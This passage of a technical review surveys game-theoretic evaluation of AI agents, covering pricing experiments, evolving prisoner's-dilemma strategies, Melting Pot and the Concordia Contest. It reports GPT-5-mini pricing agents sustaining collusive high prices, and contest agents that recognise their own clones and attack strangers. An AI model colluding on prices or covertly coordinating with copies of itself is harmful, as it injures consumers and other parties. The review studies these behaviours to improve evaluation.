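The bootstrap rule used slightly more runs than the first rule and came much closer to the target, but it still missed on average. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result also favours lucky results. In several of the experiments where sampling usually stopped at the first check, after five runs per profile, the nominal 95% bound covered the true regret only about 90% of the time. A higher minimum number of runs reduces this risk, as does keeping part of the budget for a final set of fresh runs whose size is fixed in advance.

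## What studies with payoffs fixed by code have found

When code computes the payoffs, the game the agents are scored on matches the intended game unless the code has a bug. Any instability in the results then comes from the agents, the list of variants or the sampling, so these studies are a baseline for judging games that a language model scores. Gemp and colleagues' 2024 study of trading dialogues is an early example of equilibrium analysis with language models, but it isn't part of this baseline because PaLM 2 assigned the payoffs.

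### Collusion between pricing agents

Luo and colleagues mostly tested pricing agents that use older learning algorithms, but in one experiment OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sets the prices. In each of 50 rounds, two firms with equal costs each choose one of four prices, and a formula converts the prices into sales and profit. Each firm earns 0.22 per round if both charge the competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single round, and 0.34 if both charge the price that maximises their joint profit.

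The variants differ in the strategic advice in their prompt and in the record of earlier play that they receive. Luo and colleagues compared six variants, with 40 runs per pairing. Three of them are enough to follow the main result:

- Predictor receives advice to predict the other firm's strategy and respond to it, and a record of play against tit for tat.
- Veteran receives no advice, but has a record of play against a trained agent that is good at sustaining high prices.
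- Newcomer receives neither.

| Own variant | Against Predictor | Against Veteran | Against Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Veteran | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Newcomer | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With these rounded payoffs, one firm using Predictor and the other using Veteran is an equilibrium. Each earns 0.31, about three-quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the joint maximum. Luo and colleagues list Predictor and Veteran as separate pure equilibria, but if both firms used the same variant, either firm could gain 0.01 or 0.02 by switching to the other.

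They also report a mixed equilibrium with 44% Predictor and 56% Veteran. Against this mixture, the other four variants earn 0.047 to 0.059 less than the equilibrium payoff, with margins of error below 0.01. Forty runs were therefore enough to separate these four from Predictor and Veteran, but the gaps between Predictor and Veteran are much less certain.

Competitive pricing is also roughly stable. To two decimal places, no variant earns more against Newcomer than Newcomer itself does, so a firm using Newcomer has little reason to switch if its rival uses it too.

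In this table, firms collude only when the pairing includes Predictor or Veteran. Pairings of the other four variants earn only 0.22 to 0.24 per firm. One of those four has the same record of play as Veteran, plus a warning that the other firm may learn the best response to its strategy. It earned 0.24 in self-play, compared with Veteran's 0.30.

The results also depend on the model. The smaller GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whichever opponent it faced, so Luo and colleagues left it out of the table. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models collude without a record of earlier play, but Newcomer, with a similar prompt, usually priced competitively. The original models were no longer available, so Luo and colleagues couldn't establish whether the change of model explains the difference.

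The result might also not hold when firms have unequal costs. Among agents using Q-learning, an older algorithm, collusion did not persist when one firm had lower costs than the other. Luo and colleagues tested the language-model agents only with equal costs.

### Why aggressive strategies often earn less

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing each move. For each of three prompt styles, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. The default prompt describes the game, "refine" also has the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and "prose" disguises the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation.

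*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds and uses the same payoffs per round as the ten-round game above. The competing variants are the three attitudes, and for each match a player draws one of its attitude's 25 programs at random.

Willis and colleagues observed that cooperative strategies tend to cooperate first and then broadly follow tit for tat, retaliating against defection, so aggressive strategies gain little against them. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies average 2.98 points per round with each other, while its aggressive strategies average 1.00 with each other. When a cooperative strategy plays an aggressive one, both average 1.89.

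In nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt in Zúñiga Bolívar's payoffs, cooperative strategies earn more than aggressive ones against opponents of all three attitudes. In the other three combinations, all with Gemini models, aggressive strategies earn more than cooperative ones only against other aggressive strategies.

With the default prompt, universal aggression was an equilibrium for the older models ChatGPT-4o and, by a smaller margin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 among themselves, and a player who switched to a cooperative or neutral strategy would have earned 1.55. Universal aggression was not an equilibrium for any of the four newer models, although for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference in payoff was less than 0.01. Part of the change may come from how the strategies were programmed, because in the newer study each provider's own model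 wrote the code.

Both studies then simulated selection in a population of 12. Everyone plays everyone, and one player is copied with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy replaces a randomly chosen player, and the process repeats until all 12 have the same attitude. The table shows how often populations that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players became entirely aggressive:

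| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Both papers call the final attitude an equilibrium, but it need not be a Nash equilibrium. An attitude that has died out cannot return, so a small population can get stuck by chance with a worse one. If payoffs had no effect, aggressive players would take over in 67% of runs that started with eight of them in a population of 12. No figure in the table is higher, though two come close.

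In this table, the prompt matters at least as much as the provider, which Zúñiga Bolívar concludes is the strongest correlate of the outcome. Across the four newer models, the average is 24% with the default prompt and 51% with each of the other prompts. The models' averages across prompts range only from 32% to 53%. The prompt can also reverse a comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ends in aggression less often than GPT-5.4 Mini with the default prompt, but about twice as often with "refine".

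Strategies labelled "aggressive" can also behave very differently. After rewriting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earn 2.43 per round with each other, up from 1.00. An all-aggressive population is therefore much better off with "refine" than with the default prompt, although populations become all aggressive more often with "refine".

Random mistakes favoured aggression more consistently. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, populations with the same starting mixture became more aggressive for all twelve combinations of newer model and prompt, with the aggressive share reaching between 52% and 77%. One likely reason is that mistakes set off retaliation, as they do between tit-for-tat players.

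Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But all 500 runs draw on the same 75 strategies, so the standard error doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set.

### Selection among models and in larger groups

In *CoopEval*, the models choose their own moves, and each prompt instructs the agent to maximise its own points. The six agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, with three runs of every combination.

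The study compares the plain games with versions that give players a way to sustain cooperation. In one version, there is an 80% chance of another round after each round. In another, players can let a mediator act for them according to a published plan. A third allows contracts that attach payments to particular actions. The payoffs below are averages over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate:

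| Version of the game | Equal shares of the six agents | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection here means 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal population shares. In the single-round games, it removes the few cooperators, mainly GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of those games. The newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. In the other three versions, selection favours agents that cooperate with each other.

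An agent's rank can change as selection changes the population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranks second against an equal mixture of the six agents but second to last against the population that selection produces. A ranking based on average scores would therefore place Qwen3-30B near the top, even though it does badly once users start switching agents.

Each combination was run only three times, so the averages over many pairings are more reliable than the results for any single pairing. The starting shares also matter, because universal defection is still an equilibrium in all three modified versions, and a population that began with mostly defectors might stay there.

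Larger groups can produce the opposite result. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had three models write strategies as code for three games about shared resources and common risks. When players copied those who earned more, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the method of selection explains the contrast with the two-player results. The games themselves may also explain it, because retaliation in a two-player game hurts only the defector, while a player who retaliates by no longer contributing to a shared pool also hurts those still contributing.

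### A model that writes the game

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulates nine households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, over 100 years. Each household decides every year how many fields to irrigate. Code computes the river's flow, the harvests, the fish stock and everyone's income.

In the automated version, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) turned a description of the river into two games, one about sharing water between neighbours and one about fishing. A language model then chose the households' actions. The water game the agents reasoned about offered only "high" or "low" use and was much cruder than the rules the code used to compute incomes. Even when the prompt asked for a number of fields from 0 to 10, the models never chose 0 as "low". Households kept paying to irrigate fields while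 their budgets shrank, and those downstream fell deep into debt.

In the expert-guided version, a researcher replaced the model's game with a formula that covered any number of fields, and an ordinary solver computed a Nash equilibrium. The language model no longer chose any actions, so this version can't show how language-model agents behave. Neither version estimates a payoff table for competing agent variants, though the paper presents both as empirical game-theoretic analysis.

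After 100 years, the poorest household in the expert-guided version had a budget of −246 without a tax on water use and 4,042 with a moderate one. In the automated version, the poorest household's budget ranged from −3,874 to −278 across three models and three instructions (altruistic, balanced and self-interested). Shi and colleagues conclude that changing the payoffs works better than prompting agents to be altruistic. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the version with the tax also chose actions with a solver instead of a language model. A fairer test would give the language-model agents the same formula and tax.

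Shi and colleagues also report that altruistic and balanced instructions consistently left the poorest household better off than self-interested ones, but their figures contain exceptions. For example, with gpt-oss-20b in the automated version, the poorest household ended at −3,122 under the altruistic instruction and −895 under the self-interested one.

### Rankings of providers and units of payoff

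Studies disagree about which company's models cooperate most. Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four newer models and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* also found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive in its tournaments. But Vallinder and Hughes ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last in a study of donations between players with reputations. Both the game and the generation of models differ, so either could explain the disagreement.

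Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can change what a language model does. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* tested this by multiplying the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties got smaller, while Mistral Large defected more as they got larger. With a Vietnamese prompt and the smallest penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them.

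Rescaling is a useful check on an empirical game. If the recommended variant changes when the prompt shows euros instead of cents, the result depends on presentation as well as incentives.

### Do the agents adapt to their co-players?

In level-k theories, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player plays the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that a language model retrieves one of these levels for a given type of game and keeps it throughout.

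Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

That difference alone doesn't show that the agents ignore each other, because the agents in each group had identical settings. If four players start at the same level and each matches the others, contributions stay flat even though everyone is responding. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The smallest model in this test, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

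The evidence about the final round is stronger. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game. But when the prompt announced the last round, it kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five temperatures tested, whereas a player who cares only about its own tokens would contribute nothing. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, though, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models defect in the last round.

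Cross-play gives a more direct test. In the pricing game, Luo and colleagues found that Predictor could restore high prices after a long period of competition, but only with certain opponents. It kept trying high prices until Veteran followed, whereas Veteran quickly returned to competitive pricing when another firm undercut it. All variants stopped changing their behaviour after about 30 of the 50 rounds.

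The models in *CoopEval* also react to what others do, but not always in ways that sustain cooperation. When players changed partners every round and could see each other's records, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. In repeated play with one partner, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference, although a longer expected future gives players more reason to cooperate.

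## Testing agents against unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot

The studies above pair agents only with variants from the analyst's own list. A deployed agent will also meet unfamiliar co-players, and good results with familiar ones are weak evidence of how it will do with new ones. This is because agents that train together adapt to each other's habits, and those adaptations may be useless or even harmful with other co-players.

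Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds from DeepMind, tests for this problem. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) designed it for agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. They give the example of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

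### Substrates, strangers and scores

In Melting Pot, a substrate consists of a game's map, objects, rules and rewards, without the players. Developers can train their agents in a substrate for as long as they like. Evaluators then place these agents, called focal agents, in the same substrate with background players they have never encountered. The focal agents get no further training at this stage, so they must rely on what they have already learned. Each test scenario specifies the substrate, the background players, and the number of focal and background players.

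If m of the players are focal agents, the score is their average payoff:

score = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the focal players only

Rᵢ is player i's total reward in a run, and code computes it. The background players' rewards don't count towards the score.

Focal agents outnumber background players in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each. The 2021 version also has a "universalization" test, which fills every place with copies of one focal agent, as in self-play.

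To make each background player, or bot, Leibo and colleagues decide how it should behave, train it with rewards for behaving that way, and then check it in 10 to 30 runs with other bots. The rewards can depend on events that the focal agents can't observe, which makes the bot's task easier to learn. For complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and switch between them with a short program. One bot made this way cleans a river only when other players are cleaning it.

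### Four agents and three free riders

Clean Up is a substrate for seven players, with a river and an orchard. Each apple a player eats is worth 1 point. Apples grow in the orchard, but pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and above a certain level no apples grow. Players can clean the river only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also zap each other with a beam that removes its target from the game for 50 of the run's 1,000 steps. Everyone does better if someone cleans, but each player would rather eat while others do the work.

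In one resident scenario, four focal agents share this world with three bots that eat apples and never clean. The focal agents can do well by all cleaning at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them. The evaluators average the number of apples eaten by each of the four focal agents.

The best result came from agents trained with the V-MPO algorithm and a shared reward, which rewarded each agent for the group's average instead of its own apples. They earned 188.6 each with their training partners and 28.4, or 85% less, with the three free riders. Agents trained on their own reward earned about 0 in both settings.

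The free riders may not be the main reason for the drop. When copies of a single shared-reward agent filled all seven places, the average was only 13.5, even with no strangers present. The seven agents had apparently learned to divide the work, with some cleaning and others eating. Melting Pot draws the agent for each focal place independently, a design meant to penalise this kind of specialisation. For example, if only two of the seven agents were cleaners, four random draws would include no cleaner 26% of the time.

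Published scores can hide such a drop because Leibo and colleagues rescale each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. They trained an "exploiter" directly on each scenario to show what was achievable, but in this one it earned 0, so the 28.4 was the highest result and was rescaled to 1.

### Results of the original study

The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each with individual rewards and, except in games of pure competition, with shared rewards. These are some of the average payoffs per focal player:

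| Game and agent | With training partners | Scenario | Payoff in scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, OPRE, own reward | 29.5 | Visits seven hare hunters | 26.4 |
| Stag Hunt, OPRE, shared reward | 41.6 | Visits seven hare hunters | 2.4 |
| Pure Coordination, A3C, own reward | 4.4 | One stranger joins seven focal agents | 4.0 |
| Pure Coordination, A3C, own reward | 4.4 | Visits seven players who prefer colour B | 1.1 |

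In Stag Hunt, a player who hunts stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always earns 2. Agents trained on a shared reward did best among themselves but very badly among hare hunters. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate because they had never met a player who didn't cooperate.

In Pure Coordination, players earn points only when they choose the same colour, whichever it is. For a resident, one stranger among seven familiar partners makes little difference. A lone visitor has to adopt the local colour, and the agents mostly failed to, although an exploiter earned 3.2 in the same scenario. An agent can therefore pass a resident test without being able to adapt.

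A change in payoff between training and test also depends on how helpful the strangers are. The shared-reward V-MPO agents earned 354.5 when they visited altruists in Clean Up, far more than with their training partners. Comparing different agents in the same scenario avoids this problem.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added roles, which let players have different observations and actions. In 2021, V-MPO had the best average and A3C ranked last, but in 2022 an updated version of A3C came first. Agapiou and colleagues suspect the main reason was a component that rescales rewards during training, which is unrelated to social skill. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the bots' way.

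### The contest

In 2023, a public contest used four of the substrates: Clean Up, a prisoner's dilemma, a game about planting berries and a game about claiming territory. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. During development, 73 teams submitted agents and could study 22 public scenarios, including the bots' code. Twenty-three teams took part in the final, which used 51 held-out scenarios. Most entries were run 80 times on each scenario, and eight of the weaker ones were run 20 times.

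In the final, eight teams beat the best earlier baseline, the same number as on the public scenarios. The equal counts don't show that scores stayed as high, because far fewer teams took part in the final and each scenario has its own baseline. Trivedi and colleagues also concluded that the held-out scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching how they performed. In Clean Up, the focal agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line harvest apples. In the territory game, each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. A neighbour that doesn't perform the sequence must be a stranger, and the agents attack strangers when they can.

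Another leading team planned to have its agents recognise each other by turning blue in the berry game, but discovered on the last day that it had mixed up the codes for red and blue.

Teams with high focal scores often left the background players with low payoffs. In one recorded run of the territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then divided the land between them. The top two teams got their rank from high scores in a few substrates and did very badly in others.

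All of these agents predate 2025, and most were small networks trained for a single game, so their scores reveal little about current language-model agents. But researchers still use the substrates and the protocol. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot games and tests them on a sixth, so both the game and the co-players are unfamiliar. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) instead uses three substrates to test whether one trained policy can act out ten distinct personas. The correct persona could be identified from the agent's behaviour 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

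### From scenario scores to regret

Smith and colleagues applied the protocol to language-model agents in the Concordia Contest. They argue that resident scenarios can measure how well cooperation withstands invasion by non-cooperative strategies. The focal score alone can't measure this because it leaves out what the invader earns.

In an invented seven-player game similar to Clean Up, each player who cleans adds 10 apples to everyone's payoff and gives up 15 of its own. A Cleaner always cleans. An Enforcer also cleans, but zaps anyone who doesn't. If there is one free rider, the zapping takes 5 apples from each Enforcer and 40 from the free rider.

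| Players | Each focal agent earns | Free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Cleaners | 55 | – |
| Six Cleaners, one free rider | 45 | 60 |
| Seven Enforcers | 55 | – |
| Six Enforcers, one free rider | 40 | 20 |

Cleaner scores 45 in a resident test and Enforcer scores 40, but Cleaner is more vulnerable to free riding. A free rider among Cleaners earns 15 more than they do, so free riding would spread if players copied whoever earned more. A free rider among Enforcers earns 20 less than its neighbours, so few players would copy it.

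Regret requires a slightly different comparison. Let π be the focal variant and ρ the intruder's strategy. If everyone uses π, a player who switches to ρ gains

u(ρ; six π) − u(π; six π)

For Cleaner this is 60 − 55 = 5, and for Enforcer it is 20 − 55 = −35. Neither payoff is part of the resident score, which is what π earns when one of the other six players uses ρ. As in any equilibrium test, the evaluator needs to run the focal variant both in self-play and with each available intruder in turn taking one of the seven places.

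A resident scenario with one intruder already supplies some of these runs, because the simulator computes the intruder's reward anyway. The scenario with three free riders doesn't supply any, because each free rider meets only four focal agents. Leibo and colleagues analysed the background players' payoffs separately, but they excluded resident scenarios because those have too few background players to give a large enough sample.

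The estimated regret is 5 for Cleaner and 0 for Enforcer when the free rider is the only alternative. Both are lower bounds, since another intruder might do better. Cleaner would score 55 among Enforcers, the same as they do. It could therefore spread by chance until free riding became advantageous again, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players.

A visitor test measures what π earns among players who use ρ. If there is one visitor, comparing its payoff with what ρ earns in self-play shows whether a ρ player would gain by switching to π. This is evidence about the stability of ρ, not π.

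The same test can also put a lower bound on the visitor's regret, which is how much more a best reply would have earned. In Stag Hunt, the exploiter earned 54.4 among the seven hare hunters. Apart from sampling error, an agent that earned 26.4 in its place had a regret of at least 28.0, and one that earned 2.4 had a regret of at least 52.0. In scenarios with several focal agents, the exploiter replaces all of them at once, so the difference in scores does not measure what one player could gain alone.

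These exploiters learn to beat the background players. To test whether the focal variant is stable, an evaluator would instead train an exploiter to play in one slot while copies of the focal variant fill the others.

Low regret doesn't make an agent a good partner for strangers. The contest winner's agents could recognise each other and attack everyone else, which may protect them from invaders but also harms players who would have cooperated. A low payoff for background players is desirable when they are free riders but not when they are peaceful neighbours, so averaging it over all scenarios combines good and bad outcomes.

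### Does the choice of strangers decide the result?

The ranking of agents can reverse when they play with unfamiliar background players. In Melting Pot's 2021 prisoner's dilemma, OPRE agents trained on a shared reward earned 22.8 each with their training partners, while those trained on their own reward earned 7.1. Across the six test scenarios, the shared-reward agents averaged 7.1 and the others 21.9.

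Much of the reversal comes from three scenarios in which a lone visitor meets seven players who cooperate, either always or until someone defects on them. Defecting earns a high reward in these scenarios. In a fourth scenario, where two unconditional cooperators join six focal agents, the shared-reward agents scored higher, 11.9 to 10.8. More scenarios like the fourth would have helped them, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that rankings depend on how much each scenario contributes to the total.

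Keeping the background players secret limits one form of this problem, because developers can't tailor an agent to bots they have never seen. But the secrecy was incomplete in the contest. For ten days, teams could submit agents and see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios. AIcrowd, the contest's host, had told them that these scenarios came from the same distribution as the final test. The winner's recognition signals also worked without knowledge of the bots, since anyone who didn't give the signal was a stranger.

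Using diverse bots makes the result depend less on any one of them, but evaluators can include only behaviour they know how to produce. For a game about guarding an orchard in pairs, Leibo and colleagues wanted partners that could be trusted to guard one entrance, which agents at the time were unlikely to learn on their own. They penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, so the bots stayed on their own side and behaved like trustworthy partners without any general understanding of trust.

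A large set of scenarios can also reward the wrong skills. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest's 51 held-out scenarios using labels for the cooperative skills each one required. They estimated how likely each entry was to succeed when a skill was needed and when it wasn't. The top entries outperformed the others mainly where none of the labelled skills was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

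Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have benefited from scenarios where cooperation offered little advantage, though general competence could produce the same pattern. Some skills appeared in only a few scenarios, and the analysis didn't account for differences between substrates, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Estimated regret, the largest gain from switching, depends less on the mix of strangers than an average score does. Fifteen near-copies of one bot can change the average a great deal but, apart from sampling noise, barely affect regret. Regret is more sensitive to omissions, because leaving out the one intruder that would profit can make an unstable agent look stable. For example, the contest had no bot built to copy the winner's recognition signal and then take its neighbours' land.

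## The Concordia Contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation organised the Concordia Contest with Google DeepMind and three universities for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The contest was a language-model counterpart to the Melting Pot contest. The foundation's official announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024*, lists promise-keeping, reciprocity, compromise and sanctioning among the skills the scenarios would test.

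The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Each team wrote a single agent that had to play any character in any scenario. All the agents ran on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which Smith and colleagues chose for its performance relative to its price. The rules capped the number of model calls per step.

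From mid-September to mid-November 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 held-out scenarios with new background players. The five highest-rated entries advanced to a cross-play tournament. A simple baseline called Rational Agent took the sixth place, although it had come 16th in the first phase.

### Haggling and striking

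The organisers built the scenarios from five substrates by changing the time, the place and the number of players:

| Substrate | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants discuss strategy, then commit to moves in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends who prefer different pubs try to meet in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
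| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders |

Nora and Omar's sale is set in the Haggling scenario, but the contest's merchants bargain over several rounds. In one transcript, Maeve is selling bruised apples to Linnea. She says she paid 2 coins for each apple, asks for 1.5, and comes down to 1.25 when Linnea finds the price too high. If Maeve told the truth about her costs, she would lose 0.75 coins per apple by selling at 1.25.

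Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise how the merchants behaved. The summaries praised Maeve's adaptability, called the outcome a pragmatic agreement, and credited Ivy, a merchant who failed to make a deal, with strong interpersonal skills. They didn't affect anyone's score, but a referee that judged transcripts in the same way could reward a merchant for being polite even if it lost money.

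In Labor Collective Action, a strike wins higher wages for everyone if enough workers join, but each worker loses pay by striking. Suppose there are four workers. Each earns 2 coins for a day's work and nothing for striking, and the boss pays everyone a bonus of 3 if at least three strike. With these invented numbers, a worker's payoff is:

| Other workers on strike | If this worker works | If this worker strikes |
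|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

A worker gains by striking only if exactly two others strike, so no strike is an equilibrium, and so is a strike by exactly three workers. To get from no strike to a strike by three, someone has to convince two others that enough people will join. The contest's version adds a labour organiser and a boss who can cut wages, and the workers choose again each day.

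A speech affects payoffs only by changing what the other workers do if code counts the strikers, but when a language model's output determines whether the boss gives in, a good speech might win the bonus even if nobody joins the strike.

### How the contest scored a run

In Smith and colleagues' general protocol, the score depends on the proportion of players who cooperate with each other, but in their account of the contest, it depends on the returns that the reward model assigns to the agent itself. These definitions can favour different behaviour. In the strike example, a worker who stays at work while the other three strike earns 5, the highest possible payoff, but joining them would raise the proportion of cooperators from 75% to 100%.

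At least some of the payoffs seem to have come from ordinary code. According to Google DeepMind's release notes (2026), the developers repaired the component that computes payoffs from a Schelling diagram on 13 November 2024, two days before the development phase ended. Smith and colleagues also mention raw scores of minus infinity, which they replaced with the lowest possible score. Such scores are more likely to come from a failed calculation than from a model's rating.

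Smith and colleagues don't report which payoffs came from code and which from a model's judgement. Code could easily score the moves in Reality Show, the choice of pub, the price of fruit and the number of strikers, because each is a discrete choice. State Formation is harder to score this way because it tests whether an elder can satisfy several groups and keep agreements. Without a breakdown by substrate, readers can't tell how much the published rankings depend on a language model's judgement.

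The repair also matters for the development scores, because before it the bug hid some outcomes from players. Teams may therefore have spent weeks tuning their agents to a slightly different game.

### What the agents achieved

To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores in each one so that 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible and 1 is the highest. The average score across agents and scenarios was 0.426. In one scenario the average approached 0.9, but in most it was relatively low.

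Nora and Omar can gain 4 coins between them, and the price only determines how they divide them. If 0 stands for no deal and 1 for gaining all 4 coins, their two scores add up to 1 at any price from 2 to 6. Agents that always reached a deal would therefore average 0.5 over the two sides, so a score of 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents missed more than half of the available gains.

The reported standard error of 0.005 is too small to reflect much of the variation between scenarios. If the averages for the 14 scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for scenarios in general would be 0.2/√14, or about 0.053.

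By Elo rating, 15 of the 25 entries finished above Rational Agent, and the Cooperative AI Foundation also reports that 15 beat the highest baseline. But when Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five were clearly better than Rational Agent. Most of the others were about as good or significantly worse. Google DeepMind added alternative versions of the rational agent on 25 November, six days after the deadline for final submissions, so teams may never have tested against the version that appears in the results.

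Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or the ability to discourage antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main skill that separated the best entries from Rational Agent, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

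With only five substrates, it's hard to separate the effect of a skill from the effects of the situations that require it. Persuasion is listed as a skill for every substrate except Haggling, so its estimated effect also includes anything else that distinguishes Haggling from the other four. For some agents, the statistical models predicted new scores less accurately than the agent's own average did.

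Some of the failures probably came from the language model. Participants often found that an agent said one thing in conversation and then did another, and agents also lost track of their goals.

Two teams tried a trick similar to the one that had worked in Melting Pot, where the winner's agents recognised each other. Secret AIgent looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy if it detected other Sherlocks. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26.

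### Four ways to rank the field

Elo ratings turn a series of wins and losses into one number per agent. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the usual version predicts that A wins with probability

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. A win over a stronger opponent adds more than a win over a weaker one. In the contest's first phase, the entries played with the organisers' background players and not with each other, so a win presumably means a higher score in the same scenario. The size of the difference in scores doesn't affect the rating.

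The other three rules come from the theory of voting. They treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by score, and A beats B if more scenarios place A higher. Here is an invented result for three agents in 14 scenarios:

| Number of scenarios | Order of scores |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 3 | B, C, A |

A beats B by 11 scenarios to 3, B beats C by 9 to 5, and C beats A by 8 to 6. Each rule handles this cycle differently:

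- **Copeland** gives an agent one point for each agent it beats and half a point for each tie. All three agents get one point.
- **Ranked pairs** accepts the wins in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A. The order is A, B, C.
- **Iterative maximal lotteries** sets up a game between two imaginary players, who each choose an agent and receive its winning margin over the other's. The agents in the equilibrium mixture form the top group, and the rule repeats the process with the rest. Here the top group contains all three, with weights of 57% for C, 29% for A and 14% for B. The idea is close to Nash averaging, with votes in place of log-odds.

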